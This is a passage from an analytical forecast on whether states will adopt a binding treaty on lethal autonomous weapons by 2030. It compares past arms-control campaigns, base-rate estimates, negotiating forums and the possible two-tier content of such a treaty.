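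Explosive remnants of war are the shells, grenades and bombs that fail to go off and stay in the ground. The ICRC proposed a protocol on them in September 2000. In December 2002 the CCW parties told their experts to negotiate "an instrument" without specifying that it had to be legally binding, and eleven months later the parties adopted it as Protocol V. This is the most encouraging precedent for the mandate of November 2026, which also leaves the legal form open. But the 2002 mandate did contain the word "negotiate", and the new rules dealt mainly with clearing up after a war and did not require any army to give up a weapon.

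Protocol V is the last protocol the CCW parties have adopted. In the 23 years since, they have not agreed on another.

### Why the mine and cluster campaigns left Geneva

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. By 1996 it had grown to 600 organisations in more than 40 countries, according to *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (Horowitz and Macdonald, 2017). The campaign first sought a ban through the CCW, whose parties were reviewing their protocol on mines. In May 1996 they agreed on a stricter protocol, which treated anti-personnel mines differently from anti-tank mines, and self-disabling "smart" mines differently from "dumb" ones. It was binding, so it would have counted as a yes under the test applied here to autonomous weapons. The campaigners considered it a failure because they wanted a complete ban.

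That October, 75 states that favoured a ban met in Ottawa, where Canada's Lloyd Axworthy challenged them to sign one within fourteen months. The negotiations moved through Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels and finished in Oslo. Governments that wanted a vote in Oslo first had to sign a declaration committing them to negotiate a ban by the end of 1997, and the others could only observe. Delegates could settle disputes over the text by a two-thirds majority, but they never had to. The United States took part but failed to win a geographic exception or wider definitions. States adopted the treaty on 18 September 1997, and 121 of them signed it in December. The United States, Russia, China and India did not join the treaty.

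The campaign against cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area, followed almost the same course. A coalition formed in November 2003, the same month the CCW parties adopted Protocol V, which did little about these weapons. Israel used them heavily in Lebanon in the summer of 2006. At the CCW's Review Conference a few months later, several states rejected a proposal to negotiate a cluster munitions protocol, and on the last day Norway announced that it would start its own talks. At the first conference of those talks, in February 2007, 46 states endorsed the goal of a treaty by the end of 2008. After further meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, 107 states adopted the treaty in Dublin on 30 May 2008, fifteen months after the first conference. The United States, Russia and China again stayed out.

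Each campaign left Geneva after one failed Review Conference because a single government could block it there. Both then moved fast, mainly because every state with a vote had already accepted the goal. Human Rights Watch adds that in the Norwegian-led talks, a core group of governments drafted the text and revised it after each meeting, avoiding the UN habit of putting every rival wording into the draft in brackets.

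By this standard the campaign against autonomous weapons has been unusually patient. The political scientist Charli Carpenter made this point after the Review Conference of December 2021, in World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’ Has Just Been Cleared*. She noted that campaigners had by then stayed with the Geneva talks for two conference cycles, and blamed the pandemic, the lack of a great power on their side and disputes over what is wrong with the weapons. She predicted that the next meeting on a treaty would be held elsewhere, but it was in Geneva, and the campaign has since sat through a third Review Conference. She also wrote that the campaign lacked a government willing to host and pay for separate talks. Whether one could now come forward is relevant to the majority route.

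### Two treaties through the General Assembly

The Arms Trade Treaty, which governs exports of conventional arms, and the treaty banning nuclear weapons both began with votes in New York.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2006 | Seek views on an arms trade treaty and appoint experts | 153 | 1 | 24 |
| 2 December 2009 | Call a conference in 2012 to negotiate it | 151 | 1 | 20 |
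| 24 December 2012 | Call a final conference | 133 | 0 | 17 |
| 2 April 2013 | Adopt the Arms Trade Treaty | 154 | 3 | 23 |
| 27 October 2016 | Call a conference on a nuclear ban (First Committee) | 123 | 38 | 16 |
| 23 December 2016 | The same (full Assembly) | 113 | 35 | 13 |
| 7 July 2017 | Adopt the nuclear ban (at the conference) | 122 | 1 | 1 |

The counts for the Arms Trade Treaty come from a United Nations press release (2006), *Voting Record (A/RES/64/48)* (2009), the library entry (2012) for the UN General Assembly's *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013), and Woolcott (2013). For the nuclear ban, *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks* (Reif, 2016) reports the committee's vote, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Concludes Main Part of Seventy-first Session* records the full Assembly's. The final count is from UNIDIR (2017), the UN's disarmament research institute.

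The Control Arms coalition began campaigning for the Arms Trade Treaty in October 2003. The United States cast the only vote against it in 2006. The Obama administration voted yes in 2009, on the condition that a conference would decide by consensus. The consensus requirement nearly prevented the treaty. The first conference, in July 2012, ended without agreement after some delegations asked for more time. At the second, in March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text on the last evening.

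The resolution that called the second Arms Trade Treaty conference required its president, Woolcott, to report the outcome to the General Assembly, a requirement he calls "an off-ramp". Supporters could therefore take the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. Negotiating by consensus gave weight to the large exporters' objections, but the off-ramp kept the last three objectors from blocking the treaty permanently. The November 2026 mandate on autonomous weapons has no such provision. China joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020, while the United States signed but never ratified it and Russia has not signed.

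The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons started in 2007. Its supporters first won over governments at three conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, in 2013 and 2014. Once the UN General Assembly had called negotiations, diplomats negotiated the treaty in about four weeks of meetings. The rules required them to seek consensus, but on the last day the Netherlands asked for a vote and cast the only vote against. None of the nuclear-armed states attended.

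The October 2026 draft on autonomous weapons won more votes than any decision in the table. But unlike the 2009 and 2016 resolutions, it does not call a conference, set its dates or direct it to negotiate a binding text.

### The campaigns without a treaty

Anti-vehicle mines are the closest parallel to the current talks, because the CCW's experts worked on them for years and its parties still could not agree. In December 2001 the United States, Denmark and other states proposed rules that would have made these mines detectable and limited how long they stay active. Russia and others refused, and the Review Conference of November 2006 ended without a protocol. About two dozen states then announced that they would follow such rules as national policy. States have raised the subject in Geneva several times since but have never begun negotiations.

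The military powers wanted a protocol on cluster munitions, and the humanitarian side blocked it. A year after Norway walked out, the CCW parties agreed to negotiate on the weapons. By 2011 they had a draft that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones. The United States pressed hard for it, arguing that it would cover the large stockpiles outside the Dublin treaty. Around fifty states refused because they thought a weaker rule would make the weapons acceptable again. The 2011 failure does not count as a separate campaign, because the campaigners already had their treaty and opposed the protocol. But it shows that a powerful state's support is not enough either. If the United States offered a weak protocol on autonomous weapons, some current supporters of a treaty might object.

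The CCW has had a protocol on incendiary weapons since 1980. Carpenter notes that it restricts attacks on civilian areas but does not ban using the weapons against soldiers. Since 2010, Human Rights Watch and others have asked the parties to strengthen the protocol, in particular to cover white phosphorus, which armies use mainly for smoke. Russia has objected even to making the subject a separate agenda item.

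Depleted uranium is a dense, mildly radioactive metal that armies use in armour-piercing shells. A coalition has campaigned for a ban since October 2003. The General Assembly has passed several resolutions on the health effects, despite opposition from the United States, Britain, France and others, but it has never called for negotiations. Neither gatekeeper organisation took up the cause as it had taken up mines.

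The campaign against the shelling and bombing of towns, known as the campaign on explosive weapons in populated areas, began in March 2011. It first asked for stronger international standards, including some prohibitions. Most armies would not consider a ban on bombs and artillery in cities, and the campaigners came to accept a political declaration as the goal. Ireland led the talks, and 83 states, including the United States, Britain and France, endorsed the text in Dublin in November 2022. The campaign only loosely meets the rule for inclusion in this list, since it sought binding law only briefly. It belongs here because a political declaration is also the most likely alternative to a treaty on autonomous weapons.

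### The cases side by side

| Campaign | Began | Result | Forum | Years from launch | Years from mandate to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | October 1986 | Protocol, October 1995 | CCW | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Anti-personnel mines | October 1992 | Treaty, September 1997 | Willing states | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Explosive remnants | September 2000 | Protocol, November 2003 | CCW | 3.2 | 0.9 |
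| Cluster munitions | November 2003 | Treaty, May 2008 | Willing states | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Arms trade | October 2003 | Treaty, April 2013 | General Assembly | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| Nuclear weapons | April 2007 | Treaty, July 2017 | General Assembly | 10.2 | 0.5 |
| Anti-vehicle mines | December 2001 | None | CCW | 25.0 so far | – |
| Depleted uranium | October 2003 | None | General Assembly | 23.2 so far | – |
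| Incendiary weapons | November 2010 | None | CCW | 16.1 so far | – |
| Explosive weapons in towns | March 2011 | Declaration, November 2022 | Willing states | 11.7 | – |
| *Autonomous weapons* | *April 2013* | *Open* | *CCW* | *13.6 so far* | – |

The mandate dates involve some judgment. The count for lasers starts in December 1993, when the General Assembly backed the conference that adopted the ban. The count for mines starts with Axworthy's challenge, and the count for cluster munitions with the first Oslo conference.

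The successful campaigns took a median of seven years from launch to adoption, but only about thirteen months from mandate to adoption, because most of the time went into getting a mandate to negotiate. Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons therefore may not have brought a treaty closer, whereas a firm decision to negotiate would.

### Three calculations

Six of the ten campaigns succeeded. That share is the simplest base rate, but it is a poor guide to the next four years because it ignores how long campaigns take. A treaty won in a campaign's fortieth year would count as much as one won in its fourth.

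The ten campaigns lasted about 117 years in total, and the campaign on autonomous weapons brings the total to 131. Six treaties in 131 campaign-years is a yearly rate, *h*, of 0.046. If the chance stays the same every year, the chance of a treaty within four years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^4, or 17 per cent.

The estimate depends somewhat on which cases are included and how they are counted. If the campaign on anti-vehicle mines is counted as ending with the failed conference of 2006, the total falls to 111 years and the estimate rises to 20 per cent. Excluding the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers sales rather than a weapon, and the nuclear ban, which grew out of a much older movement, leaves four treaties in 111 years and lowers the estimate to 14 per cent.

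The assumption of a constant chance is more doubtful. All six treaties came within 10.2 years of the campaign's launch. The campaigns on the list, including the one on autonomous weapons, have spent a combined total of about 39 years beyond that age without producing a treaty. If the chance really were 4.6 per cent every year, a gap that long would happen about one time in six. That is suggestive but not strong evidence, particularly since the 10.2-year cut-off comes from the data itself. Older campaigns would also tend to do worse because the easy ones have already succeeded. But the Chemical Weapons Convention came together quickly at the end of the Cold War after 24 years of discussion, so an old process can still succeed when the politics around it change.

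One rule of thumb estimates the chance without a list of past cases. It assumes that we are observing a process at a random moment in its life, so the share of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be any number between zero and one. If the process has lasted *T* years, it will end within another *t* years only if that share is larger than *T*/(*T* + *t*), which has a probability of *t*/(*T* + *t*). For autonomous weapons, *T* is 13.6 years and *t*, the time left until the end of 2030, is 4.1 years, which gives a 4.1/17.7, or 23 per cent, chance that the process ends by then.

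The 23 per cent estimate is an upper bound, because a process can also end without a treaty, as the one on explosive weapons did. If six in ten end in a treaty, as on the list, the estimate falls to 14 per cent. The estimate is not very sensitive to the starting date. Before that correction, it is 19 per cent counting from 2009, when a group of academics formed the first committee against such weapons, and 25 per cent counting from the first UN meeting in 2014.

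The rule's weak point is its assumption that the forecast is made at a random moment. Anyone making a forecast in December 2026 already knows how the Review Conference ended, but the rule does not use that information. The rule also has a modest record on the listed campaigns. Those on anti-vehicle mines and depleted uranium both reached 13.6 years without a treaty, and neither got one in the next four years, though two cases are too few to disprove a figure of 23 per cent.

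These calculations give a range of 14 to 20 per cent, and the record of the last ten years favours the lower end. States have adopted no new treaty of this kind since July 2017, a gap of more than nine years. The longest previous gap since the laser protocol was the six years between the mine ban and Protocol V. States have also been leaving the older treaties. Lithuania left the ban on cluster munitions in March 2025, before the recent withdrawals from the mine ban. Campaigners have noticed the change. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) is a guide to "campaigning in challenging times" by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and several of the organisations that won the earlier treaties.

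### Are autonomous weapons like the others?

Past campaigns provide a useful base rate only if autonomous weapons resemble the weapons they targeted, and scholars have disputed that resemblance from the start. In 2015, Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* offered the protocol on blinding lasers as a model because states had banned those weapons before armies used them widely. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), Crootof argued that new regulation was needed but that the comparison ignored crucial differences between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons.

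Events have supported Crootof's argument. Autonomous weapons are now in use in Ukraine, so a ban would no longer come before their use. The laser protocol also required armies to give up very little. It banned only weapons designed to blind people permanently, and armies could still use lasers to find ranges, guide bombs and dazzle enemy sensors. Carpenter adds that Russia or the Soviet Union supported earlier bans on weapons not yet in wide use. Russia is now the firmest opponent of a ban on autonomous weapons.

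Horowitz and Macdonald compared autonomous weapons with landmines in 2017 and found three obstacles: nobody agreed on what an autonomous weapon was, no such weapon had hurt anyone, and armies might find them very useful. Some of these obstacles have changed more than others since then.

Defining autonomous weapons has become less of a problem. In 1997 governments could agree to ban mines before settling the definition because everyone knew what a mine was. Horowitz and Macdonald thought autonomous weapons would need a definition first, and the experts' working description now partly provides one. But engineers can still add autonomy to almost any weapon, in varying degrees, a difficulty that Rosert and Sauer identify. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) puts clear lines first among the conditions that help arms control succeed. The experts' description draws a line that is clear on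 paper but would be hard to see on a battlefield.

Photographs of amputees did much to advance the campaign against landmines. Autonomous weapons now have victims too, but they are hard to tell apart from the victims of other drones. Blinding lasers had few victims, but everyone could imagine going blind. Being killed by a drone that chose its own target is harder to picture or fear as something different from being killed by a piloted drone.

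Military value has become a bigger obstacle since 2017. Horowitz and Macdonald called it potentially the most important difference from the landmine campaign, because by the 1990s newer technology had taken over much of what mines did for the major armies. All four campaigns without a treaty concern weapons that armies consider useful, such as tank-stopping mines, armour-piercing shells and artillery in towns. But cluster munitions and nuclear weapons were banned by treaty despite their usefulness, and no weapon matters more to its owners than a nuclear one. States without nuclear weapons wrote that treaty without the states that have them. Military value seems to determine who will join a treaty, and whether the consensus route can work, more than whether a treaty is made at all.

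Lack of inspections is a smaller obstacle to a treaty than opponents suggest. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, examines 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and finds that nearly 40 per cent provide for no oversight. It also finds that states made no new agreement with independent verification in the 2000s, so any treaty on autonomous weapons would probably rely on trust and reputation too.

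### What explains success?

Horowitz and Macdonald credit the success of the campaign against landmines to its leadership, publicity, arguments from existing law and access to governments at the UN, but they doubt that the same methods can work on such a different weapon. Rosert and Sauer also think that the campaign against autonomous weapons copied the mine campaign too closely. They would argue from human dignity instead of the danger to civilians, and ask for a duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban. Most campaigners talk of leaving the CCW, but Rosert and Sauer would rather challenge its consensus rule from within and press for a majority vote. Sauer argued in *Stepping back from the brink* that regulation was difficult but feasible.

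Human Rights Watch emphasises procedure: a shared goal, voting, a deadline and open participation. Wan and colleagues draw nearly the same lesson from the cluster munitions talks. The list partly supports them, because every treaty since 2003 has come from a process in which a majority could ultimately overrule objectors. But voting alone does not produce a treaty. The General Assembly has voted on depleted uranium for almost twenty years, and nobody has called a conference. Skilled campaigning is not enough either. Many of the organisations that won the bans on mines and cluster munitions also worked on incendiary weapons and explosive weapons in towns, but got no treaty on either.

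Weapons campaigns have succeeded most consistently once governments have committed themselves to negotiate. Since 1990, governments have held talks in which a majority could ultimately prevail on mines, cluster munitions, the arms trade and nuclear weapons. All four produced a treaty, in between six months and three years and four months. This record is partly explained by governments launching such talks only when they expect them to succeed. Even so, the launch of talks is the event to watch. At the pace of the cluster munitions talks, governments could open negotiations on autonomous weapons as late as September 2029 and still have a treaty by the end of 2030. At the pace of the Arms Trade Treaty, they would have to start by September 2027.

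## Could willing states make a treaty without the veto?

Governments that want a treaty can open negotiations in three ways that no single opponent can stop. They can win a vote in the UN General Assembly, accept an invitation from a government willing to host talks, or use Article 8 of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which a majority of the parties can have a conference called. But opponents can regain a veto through a conference's decision-making rules, and they probably would under Article 8.

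### A vote in the General Assembly

Sponsors would have to submit a stronger draft resolution than the one of October 2026, one that convenes a conference, sets its dates and gives it a mandate to write binding rules. The First Committee would vote on the draft, the budget committee would review its cost, and the full Assembly would vote in December. On important questions, the UN Charter requires two-thirds of the votes cast, and abstentions do not count. If the 98 states that backed a binding instrument in Geneva voted yes and 40 others voted no, the resolution would pass with 71 per cent.

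The states at the conference then set their own voting rules. A two-thirds rule, like the one in the nuclear ban talks, would deny opponents a veto, while a consensus rule, like the one in the Arms Trade Treaty talks, would restore it. The CCW itself began with an Assembly resolution in December 1977. The United Nations' *Final Report of the Conference to the General Assembly* (1980) lists 85 participating states. They ran out of time in 1979, asked the Assembly for another session, and adopted the convention in October 1980 without any rules on fuel-air explosives or fragmentation weapons, on which they had not agreed. Sponsors who want a strong text by 2030 would have to refuse a consensus rule, even if Washington offered its vote in return.

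Opponents might also attend the negotiations. The nuclear-armed states stayed away from the nuclear ban talks, and Human Rights Watch thinks their absence helped delegates finish the text in a three-week session. Russia and the United States have attended every round on autonomous weapons in Geneva. They could come to New York to propose amendments and lobby their allies, though they could not stop a vote.

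The Assembly's advantage is that it includes the states outside the CCW, such as Nigeria, which hosted a ministerial forum on autonomous weapons in New York in September 2026.

### A government that sends out invitations

A government can host treaty talks without other states' permission. It could follow the model of the mine and cluster munitions talks, in which a core group of governments led the work and only states that had endorsed the goal could take full part in the final negotiations. Norway paid for delegations from poorer countries to attend its talks, with help from the UN Development Programme.

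Some of the states pushing for negotiations have helped lead earlier weapons treaties. Human Rights Watch lists Austria, Ireland and Mexico in all three core groups behind the treaties on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. These states were among the seven that proposed a one-year negotiation in October 2026. Of the other four, Belgium, Brazil and New Zealand each belonged to one of the groups, and Panama to none. Austria held an international conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024, and Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone have hosted regional ones.

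A host could also choose a better starting text than the shortened one the expert group adopted in September. States could go back to the August draft, which the ICRC told the group was "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations. They might not need to, since Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls even the shortened text a sufficient foundation.

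Hosted talks could meet this forecast's formal requirements most easily, because even a small group's treaty would count as a yes if it were open to all states. Political support is harder to get, since a government is unlikely to put money and goodwill into a treaty that only a handful of states want to sign.

### Article 8 and the return of the veto

The Article 8 procedure starts with a written proposal to the UN Secretary-General, who asks all the parties whether they want a conference to consider it. The Stop Killer Robots campaign recommended this course in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) if the Review Conference failed to agree on a mandate, and put the majority needed at 65 of the 128 parties.

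Automated Decision Research counted 70 parties that had backed negotiations on the experts' draft by September 2026. Silence does not count as agreement, so a sponsor relying on those 70 could lose only five of them. Many were counted because of a group statement and would now have to agree individually. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in November, which leaves a wider margin, though some of those may be outside the convention.

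The threshold could have been lower. In 1980 the chairman of the drafting group suggested that the required majority be at least 18 parties but never more than 40, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Conference Working Group on a General Treaty* (1980). The final text kept the minimum of 18 but removed the cap of 40. With the cap, supporters would have had enough votes since September 2025, when 42 states signed a joint statement in favour of negotiations.

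Calling the conference is easier than adopting a protocol there, because states must adopt any protocol "in the same manner as this Convention". They adopted the convention by consensus, according to a note by the legal scholars Schindler and Toman that accompanies lagen.nu's *Final Act on the Conference on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), 1980* (1980). Mathews (2001) adds in *The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* that negotiators had worked by consensus on weapons since the 1970s, although the diplomatic conference where the talks began could have decided other matters by a two-thirds vote. States also adopted the protocol on blinding lasers by consensus at a 1995 conference, as its United Nations record shows.

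The consensus reading has 46 years of practice behind it, but a lawyer could argue that "manner" means only that a conference adopts the text under its own rules. The general law of treaties lets two-thirds of the states at a conference adopt a text unless they choose another rule, and the drafting group's 1980 report does not explain the phrase. A majority that forced a vote would still face the objection that its protocol was not validly part of the CCW. It would also lose supporters who want to stay in the CCW because the major powers are there.

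More states could gain a veto at an Article 8 conference, because states outside the CCW may take full part. Iran and North Korea, which have not joined the CCW and helped block the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, could object alongside Russia.

Under Article 8, the majority could still convene a UN conference even if others objected. If one or two governments refused the text on the last day, the others could sign it as a separate treaty or take it to the General Assembly, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did. They would have to plan for this from the start, and the objectors would expect it.

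### Has any government moved since 21 November?

No government appears to have committed to any of these procedures in the two weeks after the Review Conference. None of the seven proposing states is known to have announced a conference, a draft resolution or an Article 8 proposal, and no regional group has done so either.

The pressure to leave the CCW comes mostly from campaigners. On the day the conference ended, Løvold wrote that serious states would "now have to pursue" rules to protect people from AI weapons "elsewhere". Stop Killer Robots had been more flexible in August, when it told governments that starting negotiations mattered more than the choice of procedure or forum, and that one year of negotiations would be enough. The ICRC has pressed for negotiations but has not named a forum outside the CCW.

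The closest a government has come to a promise was before the Review Conference, at a September forum in New York, where Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, said her country "stands ready to work with all states willing to move from deliberation to negotiation". The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes her and lists the governments behind the event as Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines. Each of the six belonged to the core group of at least one earlier treaty. But she was asking the Review Conference to open negotiations, and "all states willing" could describe a coalition inside or outside the CCW.

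In a statement carried by the Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, Lex International, the philanthropic group that publishes Løvold's newsletter, credits Brazil, Ireland and Norway with leading the push for negotiations. Norway has gone outside the CCW before, over cluster munitions, but this time no government announced talks of its own.

Two weeks is a short time for foreign ministries to change course, and private talks would leave no public trace. The silence is therefore weak evidence about what states will do in 2028, but fairly good evidence that nobody had a plan ready in case of failure.

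### What holds them back

The expert group's new mandate gives states their most respectable reason to wait. The group must report in 2028, and a diplomat who proposes separate talks before then will be told to give the CCW a chance. Britain has already used an earlier mandate this way. Article 36 reported that when ministers were asked in October 2024 whether they supported a treaty, a defence minister answered by citing the expert group's task.

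Supporters have also committed themselves to negotiating in Geneva. The 42 states behind the joint statement of September 2025 said they were ready to negotiate "within the CCW", but made no commitment to talks elsewhere. In March 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the expert group's Dutch chair, spoke of a "risk" that some countries would pursue a breakaway treaty if the parties could not agree (Al-Monitor, 2026). Stop Killer Robots calls the CCW an important part of international law and has condemned attempts to erode it. Many diplomats fear that separate talks on autonomous weapons, the CCW's most prominent subject, would destroy the convention.

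European governments have a further reason for caution because most of them rely on NATO for defence against Russia. Of the seven proposing states, only Belgium is a NATO member. In the 1990s NATO members could anger the United States over landmines at little risk. Now they are rearming, many of them with American equipment, and some expect to fight beside American forces that use autonomous weapons. A treaty might forbid its members to help others use these weapons, as the bans on mines and cluster munitions do, and NATO members would then have to negotiate an exception or stay out. France and Germany would be the most valuable members of a treaty, and both asked in November for something softer than a plain protocol.

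Money is a smaller obstacle than staff. Four weeks of talks would cost about $700,000, before any help with travel, at the rate the Review Conference estimated for the expert group. But small missions in Geneva and New York have only one or two people for all of disarmament, and they must already give the CCW ten days a year. The strain showed at the 2025 annual meeting, whose Ugandan president said he had been nominated on the understanding that it would be short, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. In 2024, the UN General Assembly noted that the parties were looking for cheaper ways to meet and still had unpaid contributions to deal with.

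All of these obstacles would shrink if one rich government decided to lead. But some governments think a treaty without Russia, China and the United States is not worth having, and no host can answer that objection.

### Is a treaty without the main users worth having?

The objection is older than the CCW. In 1976 Jean Pictet, then vice-president of the ICRC, said he preferred "relatively minor results which meet with general agreements" to projects that "look dazzling on paper" and prove worthless in practice. Governments adopted the CCW in 1980, but according to Mathews, who quotes Pictet, it drew little interest for a decade. Only 29 states had joined by the end of 1991, and several military powers did not want even its modest rules to bind them. Military powers that help write a treaty may still not join it for a long time.

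Supporters of going ahead argue that a treaty stigmatises a weapon, so that even governments outside it use the weapon less. Human Rights Watch made this case in 2022 with figures on cluster munitions. It knew of no use by any state party since the treaty's adoption, and the parties had destroyed 99 per cent of their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million munitions. These figures are evidence that members comply, but the argument about stigma depends on how non-members behave. Human Rights Watch had less evidence about them, chiefly that many of the 47 countries outside the treaty with stocks were phasing the weapons out.

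The United States is the best test, because it never joined either ban. It has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991, and its last manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016. This restraint looks like an effect of stigma, although American forces were also moving to guided weapons and may have needed the old ones less. But the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Britain, Canada and Spain, which had all joined the cluster munitions ban, publicly distanced themselves from the 2023 decision but did not change it. Russia, outside both treaties, has used both weapons on a large scale in Ukraine since 2022. On this record, a ban makes a weapon politically harder to use, but a government at war, or one arming a country at war, will often go ahead anyway.

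The recent withdrawals from the mine ban are more awkward for its supporters. The five states that left (Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states) all border Russia, which never joined the ban and can still lay mines. Their governments decided that giving up mines had become too dangerous when their likely enemy had not done so.

The same episode counts against the claim that such treaties bind only states that never wanted the weapon. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012 and now wants mines again, so for more than a decade the treaty restrained an army that would otherwise have kept them. More than 160 states remain members, including Norway, which also borders Russia. So these treaties do constrain their members, as long as the members feel safe enough.

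Autonomous weapons are a harder case than landmines. When the mine ban opened for signature in 1997, few of its future members expected to be invaded. A treaty on autonomous weapons would open for signature during a European war in which both sides are starting to use them, so Finland and Poland, which joined the mine ban and later left it, would probably never join. Stigma would also be harder to build, because when someone is killed, investigators can seldom establish that software chose the target.

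A treaty without the major powers may have its greatest effect on exports. Turkey and Israel sell drones to dozens of countries, and if many of their customers accepted a ban on weapons that target people, both would have a commercial reason to make drones that comply. This would work only if the buyers joined, which is another reason to seek a broad treaty.

Exit rules also slightly favour negotiating within the CCW in Geneva. A state can leave the mine ban on six months' notice, but leaving the CCW or one of its protocols takes a year under Article 9 of the 1980 convention. Both treaties keep a state bound if it is at war when the notice runs out, which is why Ukraine announced a "suspension" of the mine ban in 2025 instead of a withdrawal. Negotiators outside the CCW could write a longer notice period, but a frightened government would then be less likely to sign.

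A treaty without the main users would therefore change little on the battlefield in its first years. It would still give its members a common rule and let other states join later, as Human Rights Watch recommends for those that are not yet ready. But none of the United States, Russia, China and India has joined the mine ban treaty in 29 years. How governments weigh these points affects the forecast, because a foreign minister who expects little from the treaty has little reason to quarrel with Washington over it.

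### How long can they wait?

The latest date by which governments must start each procedure depends on how fast they then work, so the table gives a fast and a slow precedent for each. Article 8's procedure for calling a conference has no close precedent, so its fast case is an estimate that allows four months for the parties to reply, four to prepare and four to negotiate. Its slow case is the blinding laser protocol, which states wrote at a Review Conference that France had requested in 1993.

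| Procedure and starting point | Pace | Latest start for end of 2029 | Latest start for end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly: vote calling a conference | Nuclear ban, under 7 months | December 2028 | December 2029 |
| General Assembly: vote calling a conference | CCW itself, almost 34 months | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| Host government: public announcement | Mine ban, 11½ months | January 2029 | January 2030 |
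| Host government: public announcement | Cluster munitions, 18½ months | June 2028 | June 2029 |
| Article 8: written proposal | Estimate, 12 months | Start of January 2029 | Start of January 2030 |
| Article 8: written proposal | Blinding lasers, 22 months | February 2028 | February 2029 |

The Assembly could finish a treaty in less than seven months, but it normally votes on disarmament in December. The fast dates therefore fall in December, and the March 2028 date in practice means a vote in December 2027. To finish a treaty by the end of 2029 at the slower pace, the Assembly would have to act in the next three months, outside its usual calendar. No government has proposed that it do so.

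The fast dates are optimistic. Unlike the states that wrote the mine and nuclear bans, supporters of rules on autonomous weapons want a mix of prohibitions and restrictions, and they have not settled whether to ban weapons that target people. The slower precedents are therefore the safer guide for planning.

Even on the slower dates, a host government can wait for the expert group's report. Suppose the CCW parties refuse a protocol at their annual meeting in late 2028, and a government announces its own talks that week, as Norway did in 2006. At the pace of the cluster munitions talks, states would adopt a treaty around the middle of 2030. To adopt it by the end of 2029, they would have to move as fast as the mine ban talks did.

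The Assembly fits this calendar less well. The First Committee votes around the start of November, so its members would probably vote before they knew the result in Geneva. Sponsors who waited for that result would have to submit their draft in autumn 2029 and negotiate the whole treaty in 2030. An Article 8 proposal sent at the end of 2028 would leave two years, but it would go to the same governments that had just failed to agree by consensus, and they would probably have to negotiate under the same rule again.

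## What would a binding instrument say, and what legal form would it take?

Governments that want new rules mostly propose to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. Switzerland told the expert group in September 2026 that it would judge the final text partly by whether it kept both tiers, according to the United Nations transcript. For the restricted weapons, the ICRC proposes limits on the types of targets and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use. Governments agree far less about which weapons to ban.

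### One drone in each tier

Suppose an army buys a small drone that searches a town for enemy fighters and attacks them on its own. Its software learned what a fighter looks like from pictures of people carrying rifles. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a report in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, describes how such software may instead have learned to look for a person holding something long and thin, in which case it could attack a civilian with an umbrella or on crutches.

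The ICRC would ban this drone because it targets people, and better software would not change that. The main reason, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), is that it is difficult to envisage a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law, which protects the wounded and the surrendering as well as civilians. Under the text that the experts adopted in September, the drone is not automatically unlawful. A critic would have to show that the drone cannot comply with existing law.

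Now suppose the army buys a larger drone that hunts tanks. It is still an autonomous weapon, and the crew of any tank it hits will probably die. But only armies drive tanks, so the drone falls into the second tier and the army may use it within limits. A commander might confine it to a section of the front with no villages, let it search for an hour, allow it two strikes and keep the ability to call it back. The time limit matters because the commander's knowledge of who is in the area goes out of date. The cap on strikes limits the damage if the software makes mistakes.

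If the same commander sent the drone after buses because the enemy had moved soldiers in them the day before, the ICRC's rule would forbid it. The rule allows attacks only on "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. A bus is a lawful target only while it serves the army, and the drone might arrive after the soldiers have got off.

### What the experts agreed

Paragraph 25 of the September report describes the weapons covered as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, and cause loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Because the test is what a system can do, a drone that destroys an empty radar station is covered if it could also have killed someone there. Aurel Sari quotes and analyses the paragraph in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026),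 a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law.

Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" components, which Sari thinks was narrower. Under that wording, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not be part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, he argues, a sensor or analysis software could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it might supply it with data. The chair maintained that both versions mean the same. If Sari is right, a binding version could require armies to review a lot of equipment that isn't normally considered a weapon, and the powers with the largest networks would want to renegotiate the paragraph.

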